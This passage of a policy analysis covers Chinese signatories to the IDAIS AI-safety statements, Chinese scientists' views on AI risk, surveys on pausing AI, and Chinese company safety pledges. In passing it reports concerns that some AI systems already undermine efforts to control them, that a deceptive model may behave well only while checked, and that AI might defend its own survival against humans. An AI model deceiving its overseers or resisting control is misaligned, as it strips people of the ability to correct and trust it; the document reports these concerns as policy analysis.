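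The third step is the hardest. The signatories admitted that testing gives only a coarse understanding of a model, but they were no closer to the quantitative proof they wanted instead than they had been in Beijing. A strict regulator would therefore have to stop every model above a threshold, which would in effect slow frontier development. A lenient one would accept weaker arguments, making the framework much like the companies' existing voluntary policies, which the signatories said they were building on. They also wrote that states "should" mandate testing and audits, but only that states "could" require expert approval before further training.

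China would also need an authority that can judge safety cases. The Cyberspace Administration of China already tests models before release, but mostly for forbidden content, and it has no known process for judging a safety case.

The signatories' third proposal was research on verification, so that states could check a developer's test results, and perhaps one another's declared training runs, without learning commercial secrets. Possible methods included audits, software logs and mechanisms built into AI chips. China would need such methods to confirm that American companies had slowed down. The signatories wanted new international funds for this research to grow to a "significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research, a vaguer target than the one-third of research budgets in the Oxford and Beijing statements.

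No government appears to have adopted the framework. The signatories had praised national AI safety institutes, and CnAISDA followed five months later, but it is a coalition of institutions that can't order a developer to stop. Zhipu, Tang Jie's company, had voluntarily made similar promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024. After July 2025, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* in AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese companies had fulfilled their Seoul commitments, which supports the Venice group's preference for legal requirements.

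### Shanghai and AI deception

The fourth meeting ran from 22 to 25 July 2025 in Shanghai, just before the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) opened there. The Safe AI Forum hosted it with Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The participants discussed models that mislead their makers or might escape human control, and signed what became known as the Shanghai Consensus. Concordia AI noted that earlier statements had mostly placed the dangers in the future, while the Shanghai signatories said that some existing systems already undermined their creators' efforts to control them. Concordia AI is not a neutral observer, since its chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the text.

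The signatories made three requests. Developers of advanced models should have to rigorously evaluate their safety, including by having testers try to make them misbehave, and monitor them before and after deployment. Countries should agree on verifiable red lines, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. Researchers should develop systems that are safe by design, rather than adding safety afterwards.

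The group used "verifiable" red lines to mean actions that an AI must never take, whereas most of the Beijing lines had covered abilities. An inspector can search a system's records for a forbidden act, such as copying itself without permission, and the finding is less open to dispute than a judgement about an ability. But a deceptive model may behave well while anyone is checking. The signatories' own evidence of deception is therefore the best argument against relying only on rules about behaviour, and it probably explains why they also asked for safe-by-design research.

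Fifteen Chinese participants signed, if Tse is counted. Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Zhang Ya-Qin and Tian Tian of RealAI had all signed in Beijing, and He Tianxing and Lu Chaochao had signed in Venice. The newcomers included Wei Kai and Hu Naying of CAICT, the state think tank behind the AIIA. Both chair working groups in the alliance, so people close to the company commitments had now signed a warning about losing control of AI. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun, was the only Chinese signatory from a private company training frontier models. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended as one of the hosts. IDAIS does not list him as a signatory, but it does list two of his researchers.

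As in Beijing, the scientists then presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and company executives. Geoffrey Hinton also met separately with Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and one of the two dozen members of the Politburo, on 24 July (TMTPost, 2025). Yao, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, also attended. Chen told them that Shanghai was "coordinating development with safety". During WAIC, Hinton also met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology, and told him that AI must remain under human control.

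Concordia AI thinks that Hinton probably raised loss of control with both men, since he spoke about little else in public that week, but the official accounts don't specify which risks they discussed. Long's reply, that China attaches great importance to both development and safety, is a standard formula. The meetings show that a prominent critic of the AI race could get an hour with a Politburo member and that Chinese officials were happy to publicise it, but not that he changed anyone's mind. According to Concordia AI, this also seems to have been Hinton's first visit to China, which suggests that he joined the 2024 Beijing meeting remotely.

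Yao also had a local interest in the subject. He said Shanghai could become one of the world's most important centres for AI safety governance, according to Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*. He risked little by signing a safety statement there, because the city shared that goal.

Two Chinese institutions released safety documents within days of the dialogue. On 26 July the head of CAICT presented a revised version of the industry alliance's company commitments, with new wording on frontier risks and international cooperation (Secrss, 2025). CAICT must have drafted the revision before the dialogue ended, so it is better evidence that the dialogue and the alliance share members than that one influenced the other. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, with Concordia AI, published the framework of red and yellow lines that it used to rate recent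 models. This was the closest any Chinese laboratory had come to the thresholds proposed in Venice, although the laboratory applies the lines itself and no regulator has to approve the results.

That September, more than 200 politicians, scientists and other public figures called on governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025). Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* lists Tang Jie and Tse among the first to sign. Governments had not reached such an agreement by early October 2026.

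### London and attacks by non-state actors

The Safe AI Forum and Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative hosted the fifth meeting at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names two Chinese signatories, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin.

The participants asked states to recognise AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat, and said the United States and China had a special responsibility to coordinate. They predicted that, on current trends, non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year (by April 2027). As evidence, they pointed out that frontier systems could already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser.

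The forecast will be hard to score because the signatories didn't say which state capabilities they meant. Shutting down a hospital or a power grid also takes more than finding a flaw. Much depends on who can use the strongest models, so the forecast is partly a prediction about what developers will release, and the group's most demanding requests concern those releases.

For cyberattacks, Tsinghua AIR's copy of the statement contains these main requests:

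- Governments should urgently strengthen critical infrastructure, and leading AI countries should build their own capacity to test models for attack capabilities.
- Governments and developers should jointly set thresholds that trigger testing before deployment and, where necessary, a delayed release. A "legal compact" should establish these rules, because voluntary commitments are not enough.
- Developers should give trusted defenders early access to new models so that they can repair flaws first, and should check users' identities before giving access to the most dangerous capabilities.
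- Countries should share information about threats across borders.

In biology, the signatories wanted compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other genetic material, and graded oversight modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. They asked developers of open-weight models to research and adopt ways of filtering dangerous material out of training data, since almost no other safeguard still works once anyone can modify a model.

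The London statement covered open models, which the Oxford statement had included but the Beijing one had not. The signatories argued that delays were particularly important for open-weight releases, because a developer can't recall them. Many of China's leading developers release open-weight models, so Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were signing a restriction that would fall heavily on Chinese companies. Nothing else in the series seems as difficult for a Chinese scientist to sign, although neither man runs a company that would be affected.

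The official Chinese translation keeps the legal compact and the delays, but a footnote defines non-state actors differently. In English, they include individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities able and willing to misuse AI. The Chinese text defines them as people acting without government authorisation, whose motives include ideology and profit. "Ideology" may refer only to terrorism, but a Chinese security official could apply it to a much wider group.

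No government appears to have taken up the legal compact. The AI-incident channel that Washington announced in September 2026 resembles the information-sharing the group asked for, but there is no evidence that the London meeting led to it. Chinese and American specialists already had common ground on biological misuse. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, have issued a joint statement calling for cooperation to keep modern biology out of the hands of malicious non-state actors.

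### Who kept signing

The Chinese group grew over the first four meetings, according to the organisers' lists. The Venice figure excludes Zhang Ya-Qin, and the last column names only the Chinese signatories from private companies that train frontier models.

| Meeting | Chinese signatories | Signing for the first time | From private frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | 4 | 4 | None |
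| Beijing, March 2024 | 13 | 9 | Zhang Peng (Zhipu), Li Hang (ByteDance) |
| Venice, September 2024 | 11 | 4 | Tang Jie (Zhipu) |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 15 | 8 | Zhu Yibo (StepFun) |

Twenty-five people from Chinese institutions signed at least one of the four statements, and fourteen of them signed only one. Yao is the only one who signed all four. Xue Lan and Fu Ying signed every statement from Beijing to Shanghai. Two of the signatories, Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin, were also the only members from Chinese institutions on the eight-person planning committee for *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), an international report on priorities for AI safety research.

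The group widened, but mostly towards younger researchers and state-backed institutes. The four Chinese signatories from private frontier developers each signed only one IDAIS statement, and nobody from Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek or Moonshot signed any. The signatures are therefore little help in predicting how those companies would react to an American pause. CAICT's arrival is a better sign, because its staff help to write the standards that companies must meet.

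### Progress or retreat

Loss of control was the main subject in Shanghai. The London statement mentions it once, near the end, as one of the future risks for which cyberattacks should serve as a warning. The statement does not use the phrase "red lines" or mention the safety case or the international body that earlier groups had wanted. The London signatories asked each leading country to build its own testing capacity and said little about how one country could check another.

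These requests are a better basis for agreement than earlier ones. To accept them, neither government has to believe that machines might escape human control or trust the other's intentions, because a hacker with a powerful model could attack both countries. Ministries already know how to protect power grids and license laboratories. The requests are also specific enough that an outsider could tell whether a country had met them, which was rarely true of those in the Beijing statement.

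Fear of losing control of a model gives a government a reason to stop training, but attacks by non-state actors give it much less reason to slow down. It can restrict criminals' access to a model while its developers train the next one as fast as possible, and it may even want them to hurry so that its defenders stay ahead. The scientists were moving away from the fear of losing control just before Xi Jinping raised it. In July 2026, three months after the London meeting, he made what DigiChina's *Forum* calls his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI, though its contributors doubt that he means what Western safety researchers mean.

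The Venice signatories came closest to asking for a slowdown when they proposed that experts might have to approve a safety case before further training. The London group's proposed delays apply only to release. A Chinese company could accept all of them, withhold its strongest model for months while defenders repaired their systems, and use that model in-house to build its successor.

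## What leading Chinese researchers say about AI risk

Signatories to a joint statement all accept the same wording, so it is hard to tell from the IDAIS texts where the Chinese signatories disagree. Their own speeches, interviews and papers are better evidence, partly because many were in Chinese and for Chinese audiences. Some scientists fear that people will lose control of AI, while others talk mostly about criminal misuse or faulty products. Company leaders have tended to put development first. Several people have expressed more than one of these views, occasionally in the same interview.

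### Fear of losing control

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has probably given the strongest warnings. MIRI, a Californian institute that wants work on superintelligence to stop, reprints several of his statements in its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction in both the short and the long term. In a March 2024 interview he said that a superintelligence would see people "as humans see ants". On a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, he said that nobody had a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk.

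Zeng puts some of the blame for AI risk on people. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes him asking in 2023 why a superintelligence should be kind to humans if humans can't be kind to other forms of life. He sits on government and UN advisory bodies, which gives him access to officials, but he doesn't run a laboratory that trains frontier models.

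Andrew Yao has more personal standing with China's leadership than any other scientist discussed here. He told Yicai Global in July 2025 that AI safety lacks the theoretical guarantees that come with traditional algorithm design, and that artificial general intelligence was arriving faster than people had expected. According to MIRI, he had warned a month earlier that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people", and had spoken of "existential risks". He also told Yicai that people everywhere could live better if safety governance was done well, which is an argument for rules more than for a pause.

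Zheng Nanning's warning is more surprising because Concordia AI knew of no earlier public remarks by him on the safety of frontier AI. Zheng, an academician and former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, spoke at WAIC in July 2025, three months after briefing the Politburo. He argued that AI was already showing a capacity to improve itself, and that once it ran its own training it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He added that countries or companies that rushed AI into use might gain a temporary strategic advantage but would probably weaken human oversight.

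That last point is the closest any of these scientists comes to arguing against racing. Zheng made it at one of China's most official AI events, though he gave safety only one slide.

Zhang Hongjiang compared AI to nuclear power in arguing for more safety spending, and Zhang Ya-Qin has made a bleaker nuclear comparison. In a 2023 remark that Wasil and Durgin quote, he suggested that people might have done better never to discover uranium and radium, if they had had the choice. He seems to think that humankind has no such choice about AI.

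By 2015, Huang Tiejun, the chairman of BAAI, was writing about machines that might surpass the human brain. He was mostly hopeful then, and has since predicted that general intelligence will arrive around 2045. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese AI, covers his views in detail. In 2021 he and six co-authors published one of the first substantial Chinese papers on the dangers of general AI. One of them was Gao Wen, who directs the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018. The paper lists three sources of danger: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and machine "consciousness" that people can't control.

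Logogram finds the paper muddled because it proposes using evolutionary algorithms to give a machine human values, then calls this extremely difficult in the next paragraph. Still, the paper shows that people near the top of Chinese science had taken up loss of control before ChatGPT made the subject popular. Fang Binxing, a network security specialist best known for helping build China's internet censorship system, also wrote in 2020 that AI systems that came to defend their own "right to survive" could fight against human beings.

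### Misuse and unreliable systems

Yu Xiaohui, who heads the state think tank CAICT, warned at WAIC in 2025 that people could misuse advanced AI in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains. A ministry can act on a warning like this without taking a position on superintelligence, and CAICT would do much of the technical work.

CAICT's published tests have not matched that concern. Jeffrey Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter, notes in its *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* that the institute's first safety benchmark, in April 2024, covered topics such as a model's "appeal for power". The update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucination, when a model makes up answers. CAICT may well run tests that it doesn't publish.

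Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, has long said that AI's dangers have already begun. In a 2022 speech he said people had expected to lose control only when machines approached human intelligence, but had lost it while machines were still rudimentary. He meant that engineers can't reliably predict or explain what neural networks do. At the time he considered deepfake fraud a serious danger and dismissed the idea of people using AI to make weapons. He has since warned that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells products for securing AI systems, so he has a commercial reason to stress the problem.

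Xue Lan, the adviser to the State Council, is harder to classify. In 2024 he wanted international "bottom lines" to prevent general AI from escaping control, but most of what he says is about institutions. On the panel with Sanders he complained that the many regional and bilateral agreements on AI were fragmented and less effective than they should be. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, has made a similar case for talks with Washington. In April 2025 she wanted the two countries to rebuild trust so they could deal with existential risks. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, she lists cyber operations, biological research, autonomous weapons and disinformation as dangers that one country can't contain. Both want an agreement, but neither suggests what China should do without one.

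### Development first, with safety as engineering

Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose staff do much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. He first presented his main idea, which he calls the "45-degree law", at WAIC in 2024. If you plot a system's capability on one axis and its safety on the other, the line should rise at 45 degrees, so that each gain in capability comes with an equal gain in safety. A year later he added a scale of five levels of general intelligence, each with its own safety standard. A system at the fourth level, which outperforms 99% of human experts in many fields, would have to be able to reflect on its own conduct and correct it.

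Taken literally, the law would require a laboratory to hold back a model whenever its safety work had fallen behind, but Zhou has mostly used it to call for more safety research. Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, praised the idea at WAIC in 2025 as a leading example of Chinese thinking on frontier safety. Huo's praise suggests that economic planners respect Zhou, and that they prefer approaches to safety that don't require laboratories to stop development.

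Zhou's slogan of moving from making AI safe to making safe AI implies a new way of building models, but Logogram judges that SafeWork-R1, the main model from the laboratory's programme, was trained in much the same way as other frontier language models.

Founders and executives are blunter. Robin Li, who runs Baidu, said in May 2023 that the greatest danger for humanity was stagnation and a lack of invention, not the uncertainty that innovation brings (Ma, 2023, *Quotes from tech biz leaders at 7th WIC*). Wu Yongming of Alibaba has made superintelligence his company's goal.

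DeepSeek employees rarely speak in public, but Chen Deli, a senior researcher there, spoke at an internet conference in Wuzhen in November 2025. Reuters reported that he was optimistic about AI itself but pessimistic about its effect on society, because he expected it to take over most human work within twenty years. He thought technology companies would then have to protect the public. He feared unemployment and did not propose slowing AI development.

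The heads of AI teams at Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu have also held a public discussion. When Ding recommended it to his readers, he picked out technical trends and China's position relative to the United States. Company leaders may have said more about safety elsewhere.

### Chinese replies to the 2023 call for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling on all laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Chinese replies to the letter are the earliest evidence of how people in China respond to the idea of a slowdown.

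Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360 Security Group, answered within a day on Weibo. He wrote that failing to develop such models would be the biggest security risk, and that it was too early to worry about the dangers because Chinese companies were two years behind GPT-4, according to Liu (2023), in *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry about risks*. He also said that a pause would not harm China's progress, as Jiang reports in *Qihoo 360 founder says call by tech experts for pause*. 360 was among the companies already showing their own work on large models, according to Global Times' *AI development ‘should not stop’, as new industrial revolution could emerge* (2023), so Zhou had a commercial interest in their development.

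Other leading technology companies also said that they didn't want a pause or a slowdown, and promised to develop AI responsibly. But China Daily, the state newspaper that reported this, published an unsigned opinion piece, *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023), which called for a halt as the only way to keep advanced systems controllable. One column in an English-language paper isn't policy, but it suggests that the Party had not yet settled on a position. Eight days later the internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI, which would require companies to submit their technology for a security assessment before offering it to the public (Fortune, 2023). Officials must have been working on the draft well before the letter appeared, and they chose to control what companies could release.

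Some people in mainland China and Hong Kong did sign the letter, most prominently Zeng Yi and Huang Tiejun. South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* quotes several less famous signatories, whose reasons varied. One thought people had only "a couple of years" before AI outgrew them. Another didn't agree with everything in the letter but wanted a better way to coordinate the big companies. Alfonso Ngan, an engineering dean at the University of Hong Kong, wanted time for universities to decide what students could do with chatbots.

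Huang later changed his emphasis. Logogram describes a mid-2025 interview in which he still stood by his signature and even claimed that the letter had delayed GPT-5, which Logogram finds implausible. But when the interviewer asked whether capability and safety were at odds, Huang said that one should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp. In two years, Huang, one of the letter's best-placed Chinese supporters, had moved to a position that Zhou Bowen and probably most officials could accept. BAAI itself has not produced much safety research.

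Zeng's institutes also ran a survey on the proposed pause. *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, 2023) reports the answers that 566 people across China gave to an anonymous online questionnaire by 4 April, within a week of the letter. Of these respondents, 27.39% supported a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, 5.65% supported a six-month pause on all research into large models, 30.57% opposed a pause, and 29.51% said a pause would not be effective. Most respondents (90.81%) wanted a compulsory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in social services.

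The write-up is inconsistent about respondents who had worked on large models, whose answers matter most here. In one place, 45.71% is the share of the pause's opponents who had worked on such models. In another, it is the share of those workers who opposed a pause, which is almost certainly the correct reading. In the same group, 81.43% supported a compulsory framework, and the two percentages match 32 and 57 people out of 70. If the group did have 70 people, the best evidence on what Chinese model builders thought of a pause may come from about seventy volunteers, somewhat more than a quarter of whom supported one.

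The survey's sample was not random, and the man who led it had signed the letter himself, which could have drawn in people who shared his worries. Still, almost as many respondents opposed a pause as supported one. In the comments, some thought a real stop was impossible, one called the letter "just a show", and others believed that large models were overrated and gave little reason for fear.

A later survey found less enthusiasm among students. Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* covers 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University in April 2024, and compares their answers with those of American adults the research group Rethink Priorities had polled a year earlier.

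| Respondents | Supported a pause | Opposed a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 566 people in China, April 2023 | 33.04%, counting both kinds of pause | 30.57%, with another 29.51% doubting that it would work |
| 1,028 students at two leading Beijing universities, April 2024 | 35.16% | 43.29% |
| American adults, 2023 | 51% | 25% |

The wording differed between rows, so small gaps mean little. The gap between the Beijing students and the American public is too wide to dismiss, but students at elite universities may differ from the public anywhere. In *Survey*, the version of the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, 60.7% of the students thought AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated.

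All three polls were about a general pause, not about whether China should also hold back if only American companies stopped. A person could easily support a general pause but want China to continue in that case. Zhou Hongyi gave the clearest answer to this narrower question in 2023, when he said he wanted China to keep going.

### The disagreement over open-weight models

At the March 2024 Beijing panel, Xue Lan, Zhang Hongjiang and Li Hang, who had all just signed the red lines, disagreed about releasing models. Bit Wise explains that the subject was topical because legal scholars had just proposed a draft AI law that would exempt some open-source models from many of its duties.

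Xue wanted to encourage openness during basic research and let companies close their models when turning them into products. He accepted that extremists might misuse an open model, but thought that people who intend harm can find a way to misuse any technology, including biotechnology. He saw a system for preventing abuse as the answer.

Zhang Hongjiang wanted a safety certificate for every model release, open or closed. Li thought companies open their models when they trail the leaders, and gave OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of closed companies and Meta and Amazon as open ones.

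If Li is right, Chinese companies release their models openly largely because they are behind, so a Western pause that let them catch up could lead some of them to close their best models. Xue's argument for openness does not depend on Chinese companies being behind, so he would presumably favour it whoever was ahead.

Zhang and Li also disagreed about whether China needed to compete at the frontier. Li saw many opportunities in applications, where a small specialised model can do as well as GPT-4 for less money. Zhang replied that OpenAI put some companies out of business with each new release, and that China's past success with applications was no guide this time. A company that follows Li's advice isn't competing at the frontier, so an American pause gives it less reason either to speed up or to stop.

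Xue and Zhou Bowen were still discussing open weights and self-improving AI at a forum with Yoshua Bengio during the 2026 WAIC in Shanghai, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

### Newer surveys of researchers

Recent surveys of AI experts include too few Chinese respondents to settle what Chinese researchers think. The largest, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), analysed 4,260 replies from people who had posted AI papers online. Asked what one thing worried them most, only 3% of respondents named existential risk, while about 11% named malicious use. Another 4% wrote about keeping AI aligned with human values or under human control, so the share worried about losing control is a little higher than 3%.

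In a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 8% of the 3,765 people who named the country they worked in said China, or about 300 people. The survey was only in English and went to researchers who had published papers in English. O'Donovan and colleagues compared respondents' worries by gender, sector and attitude, but not by country. They collected the answers in the summer of 2024, before the models that have since worried many people came out.

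Other projects have fewer Chinese or even Asian participants. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts, 17 of whom gave Asia as their region. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) drew on interviews with 25 people, mostly from American companies and universities. One of them, a professor from China, said that colleagues at home were skeptical of an intelligence explosion (a runaway cycle of AI improving AI) and that Chinese companies cared more about applications. This is one person's impression, though it fits what Li Hang said in 2024.

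The same interviews are a reason to be careful with academics' views in any country. Every interviewee from a frontier company said that their colleagues regularly discussed self-improving AI, while university researchers often said that theirs hardly thought about it. The Chinese researchers who warn about AI abroad are professors. Nobody has shown whether they are typical of Chinese professors, or whether engineers at DeepSeek or Moonshot talk about self-improving AI as their American counterparts do.

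### Who gets heard

Foreign readers learn about Chinese views on AI risk mostly from people who looked for expressions of alarm. Wasil and Durgin searched only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks or threats to safety and security, and say they didn't try to describe the debate about how likely those risks are. They call the Chinese scholars who worry about existential danger an influential minority. The MIRI memo has "promising signals" in its title and includes only those. Both sources are useful for checking who said what, but neither shows how many Chinese experts disagree.

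Foreign organisers also tend to invite people they already know. Yao spent decades at American universities before returning to China in 2004. Zhang Hongjiang worked at HP's laboratories in Silicon Valley and then for Microsoft, and Zhou Bowen was at IBM in the United States for more than ten years. They can argue in English with Western colleagues, which makes them good guests. Younger engineers who run large training jobs in places like Hangzhou and have never worked abroad are much less likely to appear.

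Politics also affects what Chinese scientists say. According to Logogram, sensible people in China avoid contradicting the Party, and a prominent scientist may sometimes repeat a message on instruction. But experts have considerable freedom on questions the leadership has not settled, and what they choose to say about those is some guide to what they think. Early warnings are therefore better evidence of scientists' own views than later ones. Zeng and Huang signed the pause letter in 2023, when no leader had given them political cover, whereas scientists who have spoken of loss of control since Xi Jinping did so in July 2026 are agreeing with the head of state.

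Talking about AI catastrophe has been fairly safe in China. AI Era, an influential Chinese account on the messaging service WeChat, faithfully summarized Dario Amodei's long essay on AI's dangers the day after he published it in January 2026, according to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026). Nearer harms may be more sensitive. New Savanna (2026), a blog, reproduces a press report that censors had removed posts about self-driving car crashes, and that state media had compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddite movement. Criticism of a product that the government is promoting embarrasses ministries and Chinese companies in a way that warnings about superintelligence do not.

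The researchers' warnings are at odds with public opinion in China. In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69% of respondents in China thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, according to The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?*.

Logogram thinks it unlikely that Chinese scientists say these things to reassure foreigners, because most of the statements it examined were in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and nobody had promoted them abroad. Vanity is a more plausible motive, as some experts may take up AI safety to look like members of a far-sighted global elite. Logogram thinks this is most likely among those who came to the subject recently and have said little of substance. It might explain Zheng Nanning's single slide, but it doesn't explain Huang's decade of writing.

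Few of these speakers could slow commercial frontier development themselves. Zhou Bowen and Huang Tiejun run state-backed laboratories that build models but are not in the commercial race. The executives who responded to the call for a pause in 2023 rejected it. At the time, they were about two years behind, and a pause would have hurt American companies far more than their own.

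## Company safety commitments and what the companies did next

In December 2024, Zhou Hongyi's company, 360, and sixteen other companies signed an AI safety pledge, less than two years after Zhou had dismissed the call for a pause. A company can make binding commitments about its conduct that a professor can't make on its behalf, but the seventeen promised less than the signatories of the Seoul commitments had, and outsiders can check only some of those promises.

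### The December 2024 pledge

CAICT drafted the pledge and issued it through the industry alliance AIIA. The signatories endorsed it on 24 December 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), which called it the strongest collective position on AI safety Chinese industry had taken so far.

Most of the country's leading developers signed, including Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and ByteDance (through its cloud business, Volcano Engine). The start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI also signed, as did older AI firms such as iFlytek and SenseTime and two state-owned telecoms groups. Moonshot and StepFun were not among the first 17 signatories. By January 2026 the number of signatories had risen to 22, according to CAICT's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance Research Report* (2026).

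The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) contains six promises. An unofficial English copy calls DeepSeek "DeepQuest" and MiniMax "Xiyu". The last column below is a judgement of how far an outsider could tell whether the company had kept each promise.

| Promise | What the company undertakes | Can an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety teams and risk management | Put a named leader in charge, set up a specialist team, define "realistic" risk baselines, take appropriate measures when releasing open-source models | Partly; the company chooses its own baselines |
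| 2. Model testing | Have experts attack each model before release or update; for large models, concentrate on reasoning and decision-making, and on uses such as healthcare, finance and law | Only if the company publishes its tests |
| 3. Data security | Detect poisoned training data, encrypt operational data, stop models from leaking private information | Mostly when something goes wrong |
| 4. Infrastructure security | Monitor hardware and software, run penetration tests, plan for incidents | Hardly, without access |
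| 5. Transparency | Disclose safety measures and each model's abilities, limits and risks | Yes |
| 6. Frontier safety research | Assess bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots; share the findings | Yes, but the text sets no minimum |

The second promise matters most for frontier risk, but its focus is odd. A company could keep it by thoroughly testing how its model behaves as a bank clerk or a medical assistant, without ever checking whether the model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid. The third and fourth promises cover what a well-run technology company would do to protect its business. They are worth having, but they are poor evidence of concern about AI in particular.

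The clause on open-source releases is more distinctive, and it concerns the part of the market where Chinese firms are strongest. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, counts it among the main differences from the Seoul commitments, along with stricter requirements on data and infrastructure. The companies decide what counts as an "appropriate" measure, however, and the text does not mention delaying or withholding a release.

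The pledge sets no penalty for signatories that break it. Singer nevertheless thinks it carries weight because MIIT backs CAICT and the alliance. He notes that in 2019 and 2020, alliance working groups led by CAICT officials produced recommendations and an industry pledge on self-discipline, and that regulators later built on these when they wrote rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If that happened again, the 2024 pledge would be a better guide to future regulation than to what the companies would do voluntarily. However, the earlier rules restricted products already in use, and a rule that stopped a company from training a model would be a much bigger step.

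### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies from several countries made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day of the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Like the Chinese companies later, they promised tests and transparency. They also accepted a procedure that has no counterpart in the Chinese pledge:

1. The company decides in advance at what point a severe risk from its models would be "deemed intolerable". This point is its threshold.
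2. It publishes a safety framework explaining how it will assess these risks and when it might refuse to deploy a model.
3. It tests its models against the thresholds and adds safeguards where they are needed.
4. If the safeguards can't keep the risk below the threshold, it undertakes "not [to] develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. If a new model reached that threshold, the company could release it as a chatbot with filters, but it could not publish the weights, because users could then remove the filters. If the filters on the chatbot failed, the company would have to stop.

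Each company sets its own thresholds, so a framework that sounds cautious may never require a company to stop. But if a signatory publishes a threshold and then ignores it, outsiders can point out the breach. The closest equivalent in the Chinese pledge is the "realistic" risk baseline, but the pledge doesn't require a company to publish its baseline or to stop if a model crosses it.

The omission was probably deliberate. Singer found some identical wording in the two documents and infers that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. If he is right, the drafters had seen the clause about stopping and left it out. He suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive at a time when the government wanted to show that it was embracing AI, after its crackdown on technology companies earlier in the decade. CAICT itself seems less wary of thresholds than the pledge implies. When it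 asked signatories to report on their progress, it cited OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which are both built around thresholds.

Few Chinese companies accepted the stronger promise. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original sixteen signatories, although the organisers had approached others before the summit. MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic (MLex, 2025). All three Chinese firms had also signed the domestic pledge.

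In September 2025, CAICT counted twenty Seoul signatories, which matches the original sixteen plus the four that joined in February 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and Moonshot therefore seem not to have signed by then. Singer had hoped that more of the seventeen would join at the Paris summit that February, but only the two start-ups did.

The Seoul clause would do little to make a Chinese company follow an American pause, because it depends on the risk from the company's own model. A signatory a few months behind the leaders could keep training without breaking its promise until its own model reached the threshold, even if American companies had already paused because their models had reached a similar one.

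### The July 2025 framework and the missing signatures

In July 2025, CAICT presented a revised pledge, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, at WAIC. The bilingual copy on Secrss shows that it repeats most of the 2024 text and adds a seventh promise, to take part in international exchanges on AI safety and share experience of assessing risks. The promise also covers public education and training in AI skills, so a company could meet much of it by running courses.

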